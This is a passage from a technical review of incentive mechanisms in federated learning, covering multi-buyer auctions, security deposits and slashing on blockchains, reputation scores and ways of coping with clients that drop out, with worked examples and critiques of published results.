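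Agents that share rewards have less reason to outbid one another, and Tang and Yu worried that such agents would learn to keep all their bids low. To prevent this, they gave each buyer a second network, the "bar agent", which sets a minimum for that buyer's bids. If a bid is above the minimum, the bidding agent keeps its reward and the bar agent earns a reward equal to the price the winner pays. Otherwise both get nothing. Tang and Yu intended the bar agents to push bids up and the bidding agents to save money.

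The bar agent's reward gives it little reason to do so. The price depends only on the bids, so within a single auction the bar agent does best by setting the lowest possible minimum. A higher minimum helps only if the bidding agent learns to bid more in later auctions. Buyers that had agreed to bid low could also just switch off their bar agents, because each buyer keeps its minimum private and the auctioneer doesn't enforce it. A client's reserve price offers better protection because the auctioneer enforces it.

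Tang and Yu tested MARL-AFL on six image datasets. They simulated seven markets, each with five buyers who all used the same strategy. The two strongest rival methods came from online advertising. The table compares MARL-AFL with the best rival on each measure. "Even" means that clients held similar mixes of data, and the accuracy figures are differences in percentage points.

| Dataset | Social welfare | Revenue | Accuracy, even | Accuracy, uneven |
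|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | +3.7% | +1.1% | +2.5 | +0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | +10.2% | −3.1% | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | +19.7% | +6.0% | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| EMNIST digits | +16.1% | −1.5% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| EMNIST letters | +20.3% | +5.0% | +2.1 | +1.4 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | +3.0% | +3.7% | +2.0 | +2.4 |

On average, social welfare rose by 12.2%, revenue by 1.9% and accuracy by 3.4% (a relative gain, equal to about 1.7 percentage points). Social welfare here counts only the buyers' rewards. Revenue is what the buyers paid, and on two datasets they paid less than under the best rival. Tang and Yu did not try removing the floors or adding buyers that set out to collude, so the tests don't show whether the floors work.

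### Learning from lost auctions

A buyer that wins a second-price auction learns the price and, after training, what the client was worth. A loser learns only that the price was at least as high as its bid. In 2024, Tang, Yu and colleagues pointed out in *A Bias-Free Revenue-Maximizing Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers* that earlier methods learned only from wins, which biases their estimates. Suppose a buyer bids 20 in ten auctions and wins four, at prices of 11, 13, 15 and 17. If it learned only from those wins, it would estimate an average price of 14, even though the price was at least 20 in the other six auctions.

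Tang and colleagues' method, BR-FedBidder, uses both wins and losses to estimate how likely each possible price is. Part of the same network estimates clients' values, so that estimate may improve too, although a buyer that loses an auction never learns what the client was worth. In simulations with ten buyers, BR-FedBidder won clients with a total value 5.66% higher than the best rival, and its models were 2.44% more accurate. When it was trained on wins alone, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points on average.

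In *A Reinforcement Learning-based Bidding Strategy for Data Consumers in Auction-based Federated Learning*, Tang, Yu and Li (2025) argue that most bidding methods adapt poorly when the market changes. Their reinforcement learning agent takes earlier auctions into account when it bids, and they report that it obtained 10.56% more total utility than the best of eight competing methods.

### Helping clients decide

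Clients also have decisions to make, such as which reserve price to set and how much work to accept. PAS-AFL, from Tang, Yu and Li (2024), in *Agent-Oriented Joint Decision Support for Data Owners in Auction-based Federated Learning*, makes these decisions for a client, and can pass tasks on to other clients it trusts when the client falls behind. It sets the reserve price at

$$p = \max\left\{p_{\min},\ \frac{q}{2\rho r}\right\}$$

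where $p_{\min}$ is the lowest price that covers the client's costs, $q$ is now the number of tasks waiting, $\rho$ is the client's willingness to take on work and $r$ is its reputation. The client accepts new tasks only if $\rho p r$ is greater than $q$.

These two rules conflict. If a client has 12 tasks waiting, a willingness of 1 and a reputation of 0.6, the formula gives a price of 10 (assuming its costs are lower). But $\rho p r$ is then only 6, so the client refuses all new work. This happens whenever the price rises above the minimum. The formula comes from setting a derivative to zero, but the curve opens upwards, so that point is the worst price on it.

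PAS-AFL gave clients 28.77% more utility than the best of six simpler strategies. The pricing formula seems to have contributed little, since replacing it with random prices lowered utility by only 2% to 5%.

Clients in these markets can choose among buyers only by setting a price. *Reputation-aware Revenue Allocation for Auction-based Federated Learning* (Tang and Yu, 2025) lets clients choose between rival marketplaces based on how satisfied earlier clients were with their pay. Each marketplace adjusts the share of its revenue that it passes on to clients. In simulations, the paper's method for setting this share attracted almost twice as many clients as the best alternative and brought in 49.06% more revenue. Competition between marketplaces may therefore help clients even if each marketplace runs a reverse auction.

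### Buyers that share clients

Competition can also leave every buyer with too little data. *FedCDC* (Shi, Ohl and Faltings, 2025) simulated three buyers and 24 clients, in which each client could work for only one buyer at a time. Six of the clients held data that all three buyers wanted, so each buyer got two of them, along with six clients that nobody else wanted. On Fashion-MNIST, average accuracy was 50.7%, compared with 82.9% when every buyer could use every client it wanted.

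The proposed solution is an alliance between buyers that have bid for the same clients and want to recognise some of the same kinds of image. The marketplace looks for such buyers and, if they agree, they fund an additional buyer, which recruits the shared clients and trains a model for the part of the task they have in common. Each member then trains its own model to imitate the outputs of both the shared model and the one it trained separately, using a public set of unlabelled images. This raised accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to 79.9%, but recovered only about half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has many more kinds of image.

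Shi and colleagues chose a market that suits alliances, since each client interested either all the buyers or just one. They left open how members should divide the cost. The alliance could greatly reduce clients' pay, because if the three buyers stop bidding against one another, the price of the shared clients may fall to the reserve. Tang and Yu's floors are supposed to prevent much the same outcome.

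### Are clients scarce?

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning Incentive Mechanism under Buyers' Auction Market*, argue that capable clients are becoming plentiful as technology improves, which gives buyers more bargaining power and makes a reverse auction the better fit. They say earlier research wrongly assumed that clients were scarce. Tang and Yu, writing in the same year, said it wrongly assumed that there was only one buyer. Tang and Yu seem more accurate about the research, since Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya in 2025 still described reverse auctions as the most common type. Neither side supports its view of the market with data.

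In Yang and colleagues' design, the server offers each client a payment for a certain improvement to the model. It doesn't know how efficient each client is, so it has to pay efficient clients extra (an information rent) to keep them from posing as inefficient ones. In a test with ten selected clients on MNIST, the server's utility was 9,322, compared with 9,367 when it knew every client's efficiency and 8,949 when it chose clients by price. A single buyer can therefore do well without knowing clients' costs if it has enough clients to choose from, but the test doesn't show whether real buyers have enough.

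Both kinds of auction rely on losing bids to set the price. In the earlier reverse auction, client D's losing bid limits what A, B and C receive. Without D and E, the server would need all three remaining clients, and each could ask for as much as the server could pay. A forward auction with one buyer has the opposite problem, because no second bid raises the price. A marketplace choosing between the two kinds would need to know how many suitable clients there are for each place and how many buyers want a typical client.

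The answer will probably vary by type of client. There may be thousands of phones with similar photographs, but only a few hospitals with scans of a rare disease. An increase in capable devices would not make those hospitals less scarce.

The scarcity of clients also depends on whether they can work for several buyers at once. Training takes up a client's computing time but doesn't use up its data. If clients can divide their time between buyers, as Wang and Yen assume, much of the shortage in Shi and colleagues' simulation would disappear. But a client remains scarce, however fast its computers are, if a buyer insists on exclusive access to keep the data from competitors.

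Records of real auctions could do much to settle whether clients are scarce. It would suggest scarcity if several buyers regularly bid well above clients' reserve prices, and a surplus if many clients received no bids. But Tang and Yu found no public data on bidding for federated learning, so they simulated their own.

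## The case for security deposits that clients lose if they leave

An auction doesn't stop the winners from quitting partway through, whichever side bids. The server's simplest protection is to pay only the clients that finish. Supporters of security deposits think a client that quits should lose more than its pay.

Client C in the earlier reverse auction had a true cost of 50 and a payment of 60. Suppose the server pays at the end of training. Halfway through, C has spent 25 and has 25 still to spend, so finishing is worth 35 to it. If another buyer offers C a job worth 45 after costs, and C's machine can't do both, C will leave. If C had put down a deposit of 20, finishing would be worth 55, because C would get back the deposit as well as receive the payment, and C would stay.

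The server needs the deposit most at the beginning. Without a deposit, finishing is worth only 10 to C before it has done any work, so an offer of 11 would tempt it away. When C has 5 left to spend, finishing is worth 55. But this assumes that C gets nothing until the end. If the server paid after every round, C would have 30 left to earn and 25 left to spend at the halfway point. Finishing would then be worth only 5, and the deposit would have to provide most of C's incentive to stay.

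A deposit may also help before training starts by discouraging clients that expect to leave from bidding. It will put off some reliable clients too, because they can't spare the money or don't want to risk losing it in a power cut.

### Holding the deposit until training ends

FL-MAB, a 2022 design by Batool, Zhang and Toews, takes deposits from clients but returns them when bidding ends, before training starts. The deposits may discourage frivolous bids, but Qammar and colleagues noticed that a winner can still drop out during training without losing any money. They propose holding the deposits until the model is finished.

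Their design has three smart contracts, which run on Ethereum, a public blockchain with its own currency, ether:

- The registration contract ties each client to a unique Ethereum address. Only registered clients can bid.
- The bidding contract runs the auction described earlier, in which clients outbid one another with resources. Besides the resources it wants, the server announces its budget, the deposit and the number of training rounds. The contract takes the total of the winners' asking prices from the server's account.
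- The settlement contract runs once the model has converged, meaning that further training barely improves it. It pays the clients, sends them a code that identifies the finished model in a public file store, returns their deposits, and gives the server back whatever it did not spend.

A client that leaves before settlement loses the finished model as well as its deposit and payment.

Because each bid must beat the one before, the result depends on the order clients bid in. Suppose five clients can offer 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 units of computing power, and the server wants three of them. If they bid in that order, the contract accepts every bid and the server takes the last three. If the client with 8 units bids first, the contract rejects all the others. Qammar and colleagues also don't explain how to compare a client that has more data with one that has a faster connection. The contract doesn't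 use price to rank bids, so clients have little reason to ask for less than the budget allows.

During training, clients encrypt their updates in a way that lets the server add them together without decrypting them. This protects privacy but slows training. In Qammar and colleagues' tests, 50 rounds took 4,968 seconds with encryption and 3,168 without it. Longer training gives clients more time to drop out, by accident or by choice, and means their deposits are held for longer.

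### What the contracts leave open

Qammar and colleagues say only that the server announces a fixed deposit. They give no rule for setting it, even though the right amount depends on how often clients drop out by accident.

They also don't define leaving. The training procedure takes the deposit of any client that "left the training process", but it sets no deadline for an update and no limit on how many rounds a client may miss. This is a practical problem because a smart contract can act only on information that reaches the blockchain. Clients send their updates to the server, so the contract has no record of who delivered one. Somebody has to report missing clients, most obviously the server, whose operator may have its own reasons for reporting a client as missing.

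They also don't say who receives a forfeited deposit. The settlement contract only returns the server's unspent money and the deposits of clients that took part, so a forfeited deposit might stay in the contract.

The penalty is also the same whether a client leaves in the second round or the second-to-last. The settlement contract runs only when training is complete, so it doesn't specify how to return deposits if the model never converges.

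A contract can define lateness much more exactly. *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* (2020) does so for two trading partners who must each respond within a time limit. Each puts down a deposit $D$ and gets all of it back by responding before a first deadline $T_1$. Somebody who responds at a later time $t$, but before a final deadline $T_2$, gets back

$$D\left(1 - \frac{t - T_1}{T_2 - T_1}\right)$$

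and somebody who takes longer gets nothing. With a deposit of 100 and deadlines of 10 and 60 minutes, a response after 35 minutes brings back 50. The time before the first deadline is a grace period, which protects honest people from losing money over short delays. A federated learning contract could apply the same rule to every upload, with part of the deposit at stake in each round. It would still need a reliable record of when each update arrived.

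### An experiment that cannot test deterrence

Qammar and colleagues tested their design by training a model on MNIST, with the images of digits spread evenly over 30 simulated clients. Accuracy reached 98.36% after 50 rounds when the bidding contract selected the clients. When clients were selected at random, accuracy fluctuated between 87.29% and 97.53%. Local training took about 12 seconds for the clients the contract selected and about 29 seconds for the random ones. They attribute the differences to dropouts, weak hardware and slow connections among the random clients.

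The experiment doesn't show that deposits keep clients from leaving, because the two groups differed both in whether they had paid a deposit and in how the server chose them. Choosing clients with better hardware would by itself make training faster, and would probably reduce dropouts too. Separating the two effects would have required a third group, selected by the same auction but free to leave without a penalty.

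Even a third group wouldn't have helped much, because simulated clients drop out when the simulation makes them, however much they stand to lose. The contracts ran on Ganache, a program that imitates Ethereum for testing, so no real money was at stake. A convincing test would need real device owners. The server could select them all by the same auction, then return some deposits before training and hold the others until the end.

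The even spread of images probably also made dropouts look less harmful than they can be, since the remaining clients held much the same mix of digits.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In a comparison that varies the share of clients taking part, the accuracy given for selected clients is 94.30% when 20% take part and 96.21% when 25% do. The text gives the same two figures for random selection, yet describes it as significantly worse. Accuracy after ten rounds without encryption is 88.91% in one place and 96.60% in another. These may be copying errors, but they make it hard to put much weight on a difference as small as that between 98.36% and 97.53%.

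The most expensive operations, which included collecting rewards, would each have cost an estimated 0.009 ether in fees, or roughly $17 at mid-2023 prices. An organisation might accept that, but the fee alone would rule out deposits on the public Ethereum network for phone owners who earn a few cents a round.

### Deadlines with money attached

Other researchers had been proposing deposits since at least 2018, although Qammar and colleagues found that only their own design had a penalty when they compared it with five earlier ones. The other researchers usually call the deposit a stake and its forfeiture slashing, and their designs differ a good deal in what a client can lose its deposit for.

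In *DeepChain*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2018) proposed a blockchain system for parties that want to train a model together but don't trust one another. According to the survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), DeepChain sets a time limit for each operation and gives dishonest participants' deposits to honest ones. By the survey's account, participants that act punctually and correctly avoid this penalty, which suggests that those that miss a deadline lose their deposits. Under the same team's patent application, *Auditable Privacy Protection Deep Learning Platform Construction Method Based On Block Chain* (2020), participants forfeit deposits if their updates are invalid or they behave dishonestly, but the application doesn't specify the amount.

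DeepChain especially needs deadlines because each participant holds part of the key that decrypts the combined update. In the version that the patent application describes, decryption requires every part, so a client that leaves at this step prevents the others from decrypting the update. The application includes a deposit at this step too.

*Reward-Based 1-bit Compressed Federated Distillation on Blockchain* (Witt, Zafar and colleagues, 2021) gives a much clearer test for lateness. Each client trains its own model, uses it to label a shared set of public images, and sends the labels rather than model parameters to a smart contract, which combines them by majority vote. Anybody could copy labels that were already on the blockchain, so clients submit them in two steps. They first send a hash, a short code computed from the labels that doesn't reveal them. When that phase is over, they send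 the labels themselves, and the contract checks that they match the hash.

A client that sends a hash and then fails to reveal its labels in time loses its deposit. Both steps take place on the blockchain, so the contract can detect which clients missed the deadline without relying on a report from a server. But clients send the hash only after they finish training, so the rule doesn't cover a client that quits during training.

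Such a client may still lose money, because the deposits also pay for the rewards. A client gets back more than it deposited if its labels contribute more than average, and less if they contribute less. An honest and punctual client can therefore lose part of its deposit because its data is poor.

Witt and colleagues tested the scheme with ten simulated clients in a single round and left out clients that lag behind. They checked whether clients earn higher rewards for effort and honest labelling, so the tests provide no evidence on whether the deadline works.

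The more recent *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (Onobhayedo and Oamen, 2025) describes a system for 10,000 or more devices in which a committee combines the updates and proves that it has done so correctly. Its graded penalties are for faults in the committee's work: 30% of the stake for an invalid proof, 20% for unfairly favouring certain clients when recovering from dropouts, and 10% for a "liveness failure" that prevents a round from finishing. The 10% penalty does not apply to a phone that goes offline.

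Clients in this system put down a stake of at least $10, but Onobhayedo and Oamen set no penalty for dropping out. The committee uses cryptography to finish the round without the missing client. The stake is mainly meant to make fake identities expensive. In one worked example, 10,000 clients share $700 a round, an average of 7 cents each, so a client would have to take part in about 143 rounds to earn as much as the minimum stake. The system exists only as a design, so there is no evidence on how many phone owners would agree to put down a stake.

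### Deposits against bad updates

Other designs take a client's deposit because its work is bad. The server can easily see that an update is missing, though it can't tell why. A bad update is harder to detect because it arrives on time and looks much like a good one until somebody tests it.

*OVIG* (2026) shows how a deposit can add to the penalty for failing an imperfect test. In this design, a model's owner hires a provider to do the training, and a committee checks a random sample of the work. The provider gets its reward and its deposit back if the sample passes, and otherwise loses the reward and some or all of the deposit.

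Suppose the reward is 100 and honest training costs 80, while a cheat spends nothing. The committee catches 60% of cheats and wrongly rejects 1% of honest work. Without a deposit, an honest provider expects to make 19 and a cheat expects to make 40. A deposit of 50 lowers the honest provider's expected profit only slightly, to 18.5, but cuts the cheat's to 10, so honest training becomes the better choice.

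The same reasoning applies to clients that leave, but with different numbers. The server would notice almost every missing update, so the chance of catching a client that leaves is close to 100%. However, honest clients that drop out by accident would also lose their deposits, and for phones this could be much more than 1% of honest clients.

*BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) uses deposits to discourage backdoors. An attacker might add a certain logo to pictures of blue cars and label them as planes, so that the finished model makes the same mistake whenever the logo appears. If another client accuses the attacker and a check confirms the accusation, the attacker's deposit goes to the remaining clients. An accuser that is wrong loses its own deposit.

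The timing of the refunds undermines this penalty. Desai and colleagues want to catch attackers even when somebody discovers the backdoor after training ends, but the contract returns all deposits when the model converges, so the attacker may have no deposit left to lose.

*BlockFLA* has no penalty for leaving, even though the system waits for an update from every client before it combines them. If one client disappears, training stops, the model doesn't converge, and the contract never reaches the point at which it returns deposits, so every client loses access to its money, including those that stayed. The design pays clients more for sending their updates quickly, which may discourage delays but does not restart training after a client leaves.

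*Decentralized Federated Learning Based on Committees and Blockchain* (2022) describes a more gradual penalty. A client whose model scores below a threshold loses part of its deposit, and repeated low scores shrink the deposit exponentially. An honest client can therefore stay in after one bad round.

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which clients judge the work. Each round, the system randomly chooses some clients as proposers, which train and send updates, and others as voters, which test the combined model on their own data. Everybody puts down a fixed stake. If most voters reject the combined model, the system discards it and all the proposers lose their stakes, including the honest ones. The money goes into a pool for proposers in a later successful round. Voters in the minority lose their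 stakes to the majority.

Dong and colleagues simulated this with 50 clients that predicted whether borrowers would repay their loans. When 40% of the clients were malicious, accuracy was 95.5% with voting and 70.9% without it, compared with 97.5% when no clients were malicious. When only 10% were malicious, voting made almost no difference.

As in Qammar and colleagues' experiment, the simulated clients did not respond to the penalty. The malicious ones kept sending harmful updates until they ran out of money and the system removed them. The results therefore support letting clients vote on updates and removing repeat offenders, but they don't show that the risk of losing a stake would make anyone behave better. With larger stakes, the system removed attackers sooner, but when there were many attackers, it also removed honest clients sooner.

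Dong and colleagues assume that computing power and communication are unlimited, so they need no rule for dropouts. Their published procedure would handle dropouts strangely. After a successful vote, it divides the pool among all the proposers chosen for the round without checking that each one sent an update, so a proposer that had gone offline would still get a share. An offline voter would lose its stake, because the procedure takes the stake of every voter that did not vote with the majority.

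### Who gets the forfeited money

| Design | Reason for forfeiture | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepChain*, Weng and colleagues | dishonesty and, apparently, missed deadlines | left open | honest participants |
| *BlockFLA*, Desai and colleagues | planting a backdoor | whole deposit | remaining clients |
| Witt and colleagues | late labels or false label counts | deposit | not specified |
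| Dong and colleagues, proposers | voters reject the combined model | fixed stake | later proposers |
| Dong and colleagues, voters | voting with the minority | fixed stake | majority voters |
| Qammar and colleagues | leaving before training ends | whole deposit | not specified |
| Onobhayedo and Oamen | faults by the committee, not clients | 10% to 30% of stake | not specified |

Of the designs in the table, only Qammar and colleagues' clearly takes a client's deposit for leaving partway through training.

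Giving a lost deposit to the other clients makes sense if the departure hurts them, as it would in *DeepChain*, but it also gives them a reason to force others out. If the server is paying for the training, it bears much of the loss and could use the deposit to hire a replacement, but it would then gain from declaring that a client had left. The contract could instead destroy the deposit, which would remove both incentives but leave the loss uncompensated.

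### Stakes on working networks

FLock, a company with a decentralised training network, already requires every participant to put up tokens as collateral before joining a task, according to its *Voting Process*. Its federated learning product, FL Alliance, randomly makes participants proposers or voters in each round. According to FLock's *deep dive*, this design comes from the company's previous work. The rules closely resemble those in a paper by Dong and colleagues, which FLock helped to fund. One of the researchers worked at FLock.

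Under the rules in FLock's *4. Rewards*, proposers earn a reward if the overall vote on their round is zero or positive, and lose staked tokens if it is negative. Voters on the losing side also lose tokens. These rules penalise bad work and being outvoted, but not explicitly leaving, since they don't cover proposers that fail to send an update or voters that fail to vote.

Rewards also depend on the size of the stake. In an example in FLock's *fl nodes*, two participants stake 50 tokens each and two stake 100 each. If a participant with 50 tokens staked and one with 100 train in the same round, the one with the larger stake earns twice as much for the same job. The stake is therefore partly an investment, and a client with little money will earn less however good its data is.

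Ethereum, which is unrelated to federated learning, has explicit rules for participants that go offline. Its validators are computers that vote on which records to add to the blockchain, and their owners must put down a stake. eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide to how Ethereum works, distinguishes two kinds of penalty. A validator that misses a vote, or votes late or incorrectly, usually loses a small amount, which the network destroys. Slashing is a severe penalty that also expels the validator, and it applies to a few specific kinds of misconduct.

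This approach avoids having to work out why a validator went offline. The penalty is small enough for an owner to tolerate after a power cut, but it still gives owners a reason to keep their machines running. The approach may not work well for small groups. One missed vote hardly matters among thousands of validators, but a consortium of five hospitals might badly need each hospital's scans, and a penalty that is tolerable after a power cut may be too small to stop a hospital that wants to leave.

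## The case for handling dropouts without deposits

Deposits burden honest clients, so they are worth using only if dropouts do substantial damage and the server has no less burdensome way to limit it. Google trains models on millions of phones without deposits, mostly by ensuring that training depends little on any single phone.

### Selecting spare clients

In Google's system, the server invites a few hundred phones to each round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) reports that on average between 6% and 10% of them drop out. They do so because of computing errors or network failures, or because they stop meeting the conditions for training.

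The server typically selects 130% of the phones it needs. If it needs 300 updates, it selects 390 phones, and about 351 finish if 10% drop out. The server can then use the first 300 updates, so selecting extra phones also avoids waiting for the slowest 51. If too few phones report in time, the server abandons the round and continues from the last completed model. Training a keyboard model took 3,000 rounds of two or three minutes each, so losing one round adds little delay.

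Bonawitz and colleagues present these numbers only as examples from one system. The numbers cover accidental dropouts among phones whose owners were not working for pay, so they don't show how often paid clients would leave for a better offer. Spares help most when dropouts are random. If phones in one region tend to lose their connections, spares from elsewhere maintain the number of updates but don't replace the data missing from that region.

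Dropouts also complicate the cryptography that hides individual updates from the server. *DeepChain* needs every client's help to decrypt the combined update, but Google's method works as long as enough phones stay. If a phone leaves before uploading its masked update, it is left out of the total. If it leaves afterwards, the remaining phones can reveal what the server needs to unmask the sum. *LightSecAgg* (2021) describes a faster method and tests it with 10%, 30% and 50% of clients disappearing after they upload. It calls these rates realistic, citing Google's figures, but its evidence for the higher rates is that only about 10,000 of 10 million phones take part at once, which measures how many phones are available rather than how many drop out after the server selects them.

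Spares are cheap for Google because it doesn't pay the phones. In the earlier auction, the server hired three of five clients at a price of 60 each. If it hired a fourth as a spare, the price would rise to the new lowest losing bid, 90, and the total would rise from 180 to 360. With thousands of similar clients, hiring one more would barely change the price. Spares therefore suit large markets of phones much better than small groups of organisations.

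### How much accuracy a dropout costs

Even a small group can cope with clients that come and go. In *Keep It Simple*, Huang, Sohail and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise weeds in images from three rural sites, which had about 60,000, 30,000 and 6,000 samples. They made one site at a time drop out at random. Accuracy barely changed when the largest site took part in three quarters of the rounds, and fell by less than 15% when it took part in only a quarter. When either of the other two sites dropped out instead, accuracy fell by less than 5%.

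They also compared failed uploads with failed downloads. Failed downloads did more harm, presumably because the site went on training an outdated model. A server could reduce that problem by checking which version of the model an update came from.

These sites always came back, but in *Mitigating Persistent Client Dropout in Asynchronous Decentralized Federated Learning*, Stępka, Gisolfi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when one of three clients leaves for good. The clients exchanged models directly, without a server, and one disappeared after the fifth of 200 rounds. When all three had similar images of handwritten digits, final accuracy was 94%, compared with 95% when no client left. When each client held different digits, accuracy was 55%, compared with 93%. The missing client had three or four of the ten digits, so a model that never learned them could get only 60% to 70% right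 at best.

Stępka and colleagues recovered part of the loss by generating artificial data from the missing client's last model and training a stand-in client on it. This raised accuracy in the harder case from 55% to 75%. But the technique comes from attacks that try to extract private data, and a hospital that has left a project may object to others reconstructing its records. The technique also needs the client's own model, which the server does not have if it uses cryptography that reveals only the total across clients.

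The experiments used simple models and at most 200 examples per client, so the exact losses may not carry over to larger projects. They do show that a server can tolerate losing one of many similar phones, but a consortium needs to keep a client that is its only source of certain records. The organisations that Kuo and colleagues interviewed already used contracts to keep clients from dropping out.

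### Auctions that allow for failure

Instead of hiring spares, a server can favour clients that are likely to finish. The availability windows described earlier cover absences that clients can foresee. *A Multi-Dimensional Reverse Auction Mechanism for Volatile Federated Learning* (2024) proposes an auction called MRATR that also allows for unexpected delays. It estimates the chance that a client will finish on time as

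$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda(T - \eta x - \alpha/R)}$$

Here $T$ is the time limit for the round, $\eta x$ is the time needed to train on $x$ examples, and $\alpha/R$ is the time needed to upload the model. The time left over is the client's slack. The client's average unexpected delay is $1/\lambda$. If that delay is 10 minutes and the client has 20 minutes of slack, its chance of finishing is 86%. If the server gives it more data and the slack shrinks to 10 minutes, its chance falls to 63%.

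The server then scores each additional example by

$$v = \frac{P \times \text{reputation}}{c}$$

where $c$ is the price per example. It keeps adding the example with the highest score until doing so no longer increases social welfare. Suppose two clients have the same reputation, but one has a 90% chance of finishing and the other 60%. The second can still compete if it asks for no more than two thirds of the first client's price. An unreliable client therefore has to be cheaper, but it doesn't have to put any money at risk beforehand.

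Clients that miss the time limit receive nothing, so MRATR divides the pay of those that finish by $P$, the probability of finishing. A client that should earn 40 on average and has an 80% chance of finishing gets 50 when it succeeds. This compensates honest clients for the times they miss the limit by accident, whereas a deposit would add to their losses.

The published payment rule, though, mistakenly leaves out the winner's reputation. Suppose two clients are certain to finish. Client A has a reputation of 2 and a true cost of 10, and client B has a reputation of 1 and a true cost of 8. A wins, with a score of 0.2 against 0.125, but the rule pays it 1/0.125, or 8, which is less than its cost. The critical payment would be 2/0.125, or 16.

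In simulations on CIFAR-10, MRATR reached 5.4% higher accuracy than RRAFL, an earlier auction that uses reputation and price but not completion time, and needed 28.6% fewer rounds. It beat an auction that used completion time but not reputation by 14.7%. The auctions differed in other ways, but choosing clients with good data seems to have mattered more than predicting who would finish.

### Newcomers and unlucky clients

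Most reputation scores in these designs measure the quality of a client's updates. MRATR compares the accuracy of each client's model with the average and with the combined model, and gives recent tasks more weight. It treats a high score as a sign that the client is reliable, but a client with excellent data can still drop out because of a bad connection. A score meant to predict dropouts should also count missed deadlines.

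*Addressing Data Quality Decompensation in Federated Learning via Dynamic Client Selection* (Fei, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) proposes SBRO-FL, in which the server chooses the set of clients with the highest total reputation that its budget allows. All clients start with a reputation of zero. A client gains reputation when it improves the model, and gains more if its bid was low. It loses reputation when it makes the model worse, and the penalty grows quickly if it has several bad results in the last five rounds it took part in. An honest client can therefore recover more easily from one bad round than from several in a row.

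To give others a chance, the server halves a client's score for each of the previous five rounds in which it took part. A client chosen in three of those rounds keeps only an eighth of its score. (As printed, the scoring formula gives a client one point below the average the same score as one that is one point above it, so a minus sign is presumably missing.)

In tests with 40 clients, 32 of which had many wrong labels, SBRO-FL averaged 76.3% accuracy across four datasets, compared with 69.2% for random selection and 78.2% for choosing only from the eight good clients. Fei and colleagues tested how well the server avoids bad data, so the results don't show whether it also avoids clients that drop out.

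Stricter systems can expel honest clients. *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025) describes a payment scheme, without an auction, that rewards clients for their contribution, speed and reliability. A client counts as unreliable if it takes much longer than its declared resources imply, or if its updates look unusual. In simulations with 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, the system removed every dishonest client and no honest ones when all the clients had similar data. When the clients had uneven data about people's incomes, the strictest setting removed ten honest clients as well as the ten dishonest ones. The most lenient setting kept all the honest clients, but it also kept an average of 1.4 dishonest ones.

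A client that wants more work can lose as much money from a damaged reputation as from a forfeited deposit, because it gives up future earnings. Relying on reputation also lets clients join without cash, which makes it easier for poor clients to take part. But the threat of losing reputation works only on clients that expect to return and can't start again under a false name.

### Recruiting a few clients at a time

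A server that hires all its clients before training begins has to commit to clients it knows little about. *Hire When You Need to* (Tan, 2023) proposes GPS-AFL, which runs a new auction at each step of training. If the model is improving fast enough, the server hires only the lowest bidder and saves the rest of that step's budget. If progress falls behind, it spends more and hires clients with reputations of at least 0.7.

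The reputation formula is

$$\frac{g + 1}{g + b + 2}$$

where $g$ and $b$ are the client's good and bad results, with older results counting for less. A newcomer starts at 0.5. If older results kept their full weight, two good results would raise it to 0.75, enough to pass the threshold. One bad result would then lower it to 0.6, and the client would need two more good ones to qualify again. Newcomers and clients below the threshold can still win work by bidding low while the model is on track, so a bad spell doesn't shut them out for good.

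A result counts as good if the client's own model is at least as accurate as the previous combined model. That could be unfair to an honest client with unusual data. GPS-AFL pays winners their own bids, as *FMore* does, so clients have the same reason to overstate their costs, although Tan argues that they will bid truthfully. The server makes overstating easier by announcing all the bids after every step.

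Tan reports that GPS-AFL cut costs by an average of 33.65% compared with RRAFL, the best rival, but that figure is how much more RRAFL cost than GPS-AFL. The savings on the three image datasets were about 10%, 25% and 36% of RRAFL's costs, or 24% on average. GPS-AFL's total utility, which is accuracy minus costs, was 2.91% higher.

Repeated auctions should also make dropouts easier to handle, since the server can hire another client at the next step. The experiments measured only cost and utility, so they don't show how well this would work. It probably wouldn't help much in a consortium with no suitable replacement.

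### Clients that leave once they are satisfied

Some clients leave because the model is already good enough for them. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (Han, Patel and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each client wants its error on its own data to fall below a certain level. Further rounds would use its resources without benefiting it, so it leaves for good as soon as it downloads a model that meets its target. In one of the paper's simulations on CIFAR-10, average accuracy peaked at about 46% before any client left and fell to about 22% as clients departed.

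Such departures are harmless if the remaining clients' data covers what the missing client needed. But Han and colleagues prove that a method cannot always prevent harmful departures if it gives every client's update equal weight. A simplified version of their example shows why.

Suppose a model has two parameters, $x$ and $y$. Client 1's error is $y$ and client 2's error is $x - y$, with negative values counting as zero. Training starts at $x = 2$ and $y = 1$, so both errors are 1. Client 1's update lowers $y$, while client 2's update lowers $x$ and raises $y$. When the server averages the updates, the changes to $y$ cancel out and only $x$ falls. As $x$ approaches 1, client 2's error approaches zero and client 2 leaves. Client 1's updates then lower $y$ to 0, which raises client 2's error back to 1. Both clients would have had zero error if both parameters had reached 0.

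Han and colleagues' algorithm, ADA-GD, predicts which clients are about to reach their targets. It then removes any part of the other clients' updates that would change the errors of the clients near their targets. In the example, the server detects that client 2 is nearly satisfied and lowers $x$ and $y$ by the same amount. Their difference doesn't change, so client 2 remains just short of its target and keeps working. Training stops when both clients are nearly satisfied.

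They prove that no client leaves and that the final average error is close to the target, under fairly strict conditions:

- Each client's error is a smooth, convex function of the parameters, which means it has no misleading low points. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition.
- Some single model is perfect for every client.
- The clients' updates never point in directions that make it impossible to help one without affecting another.
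- The server receives exact updates, takes small steps and starts from a model that satisfies nobody.

The proof gives no limit on how long training might take. It also assumes one step of local training per round, whereas Federated Averaging uses many.

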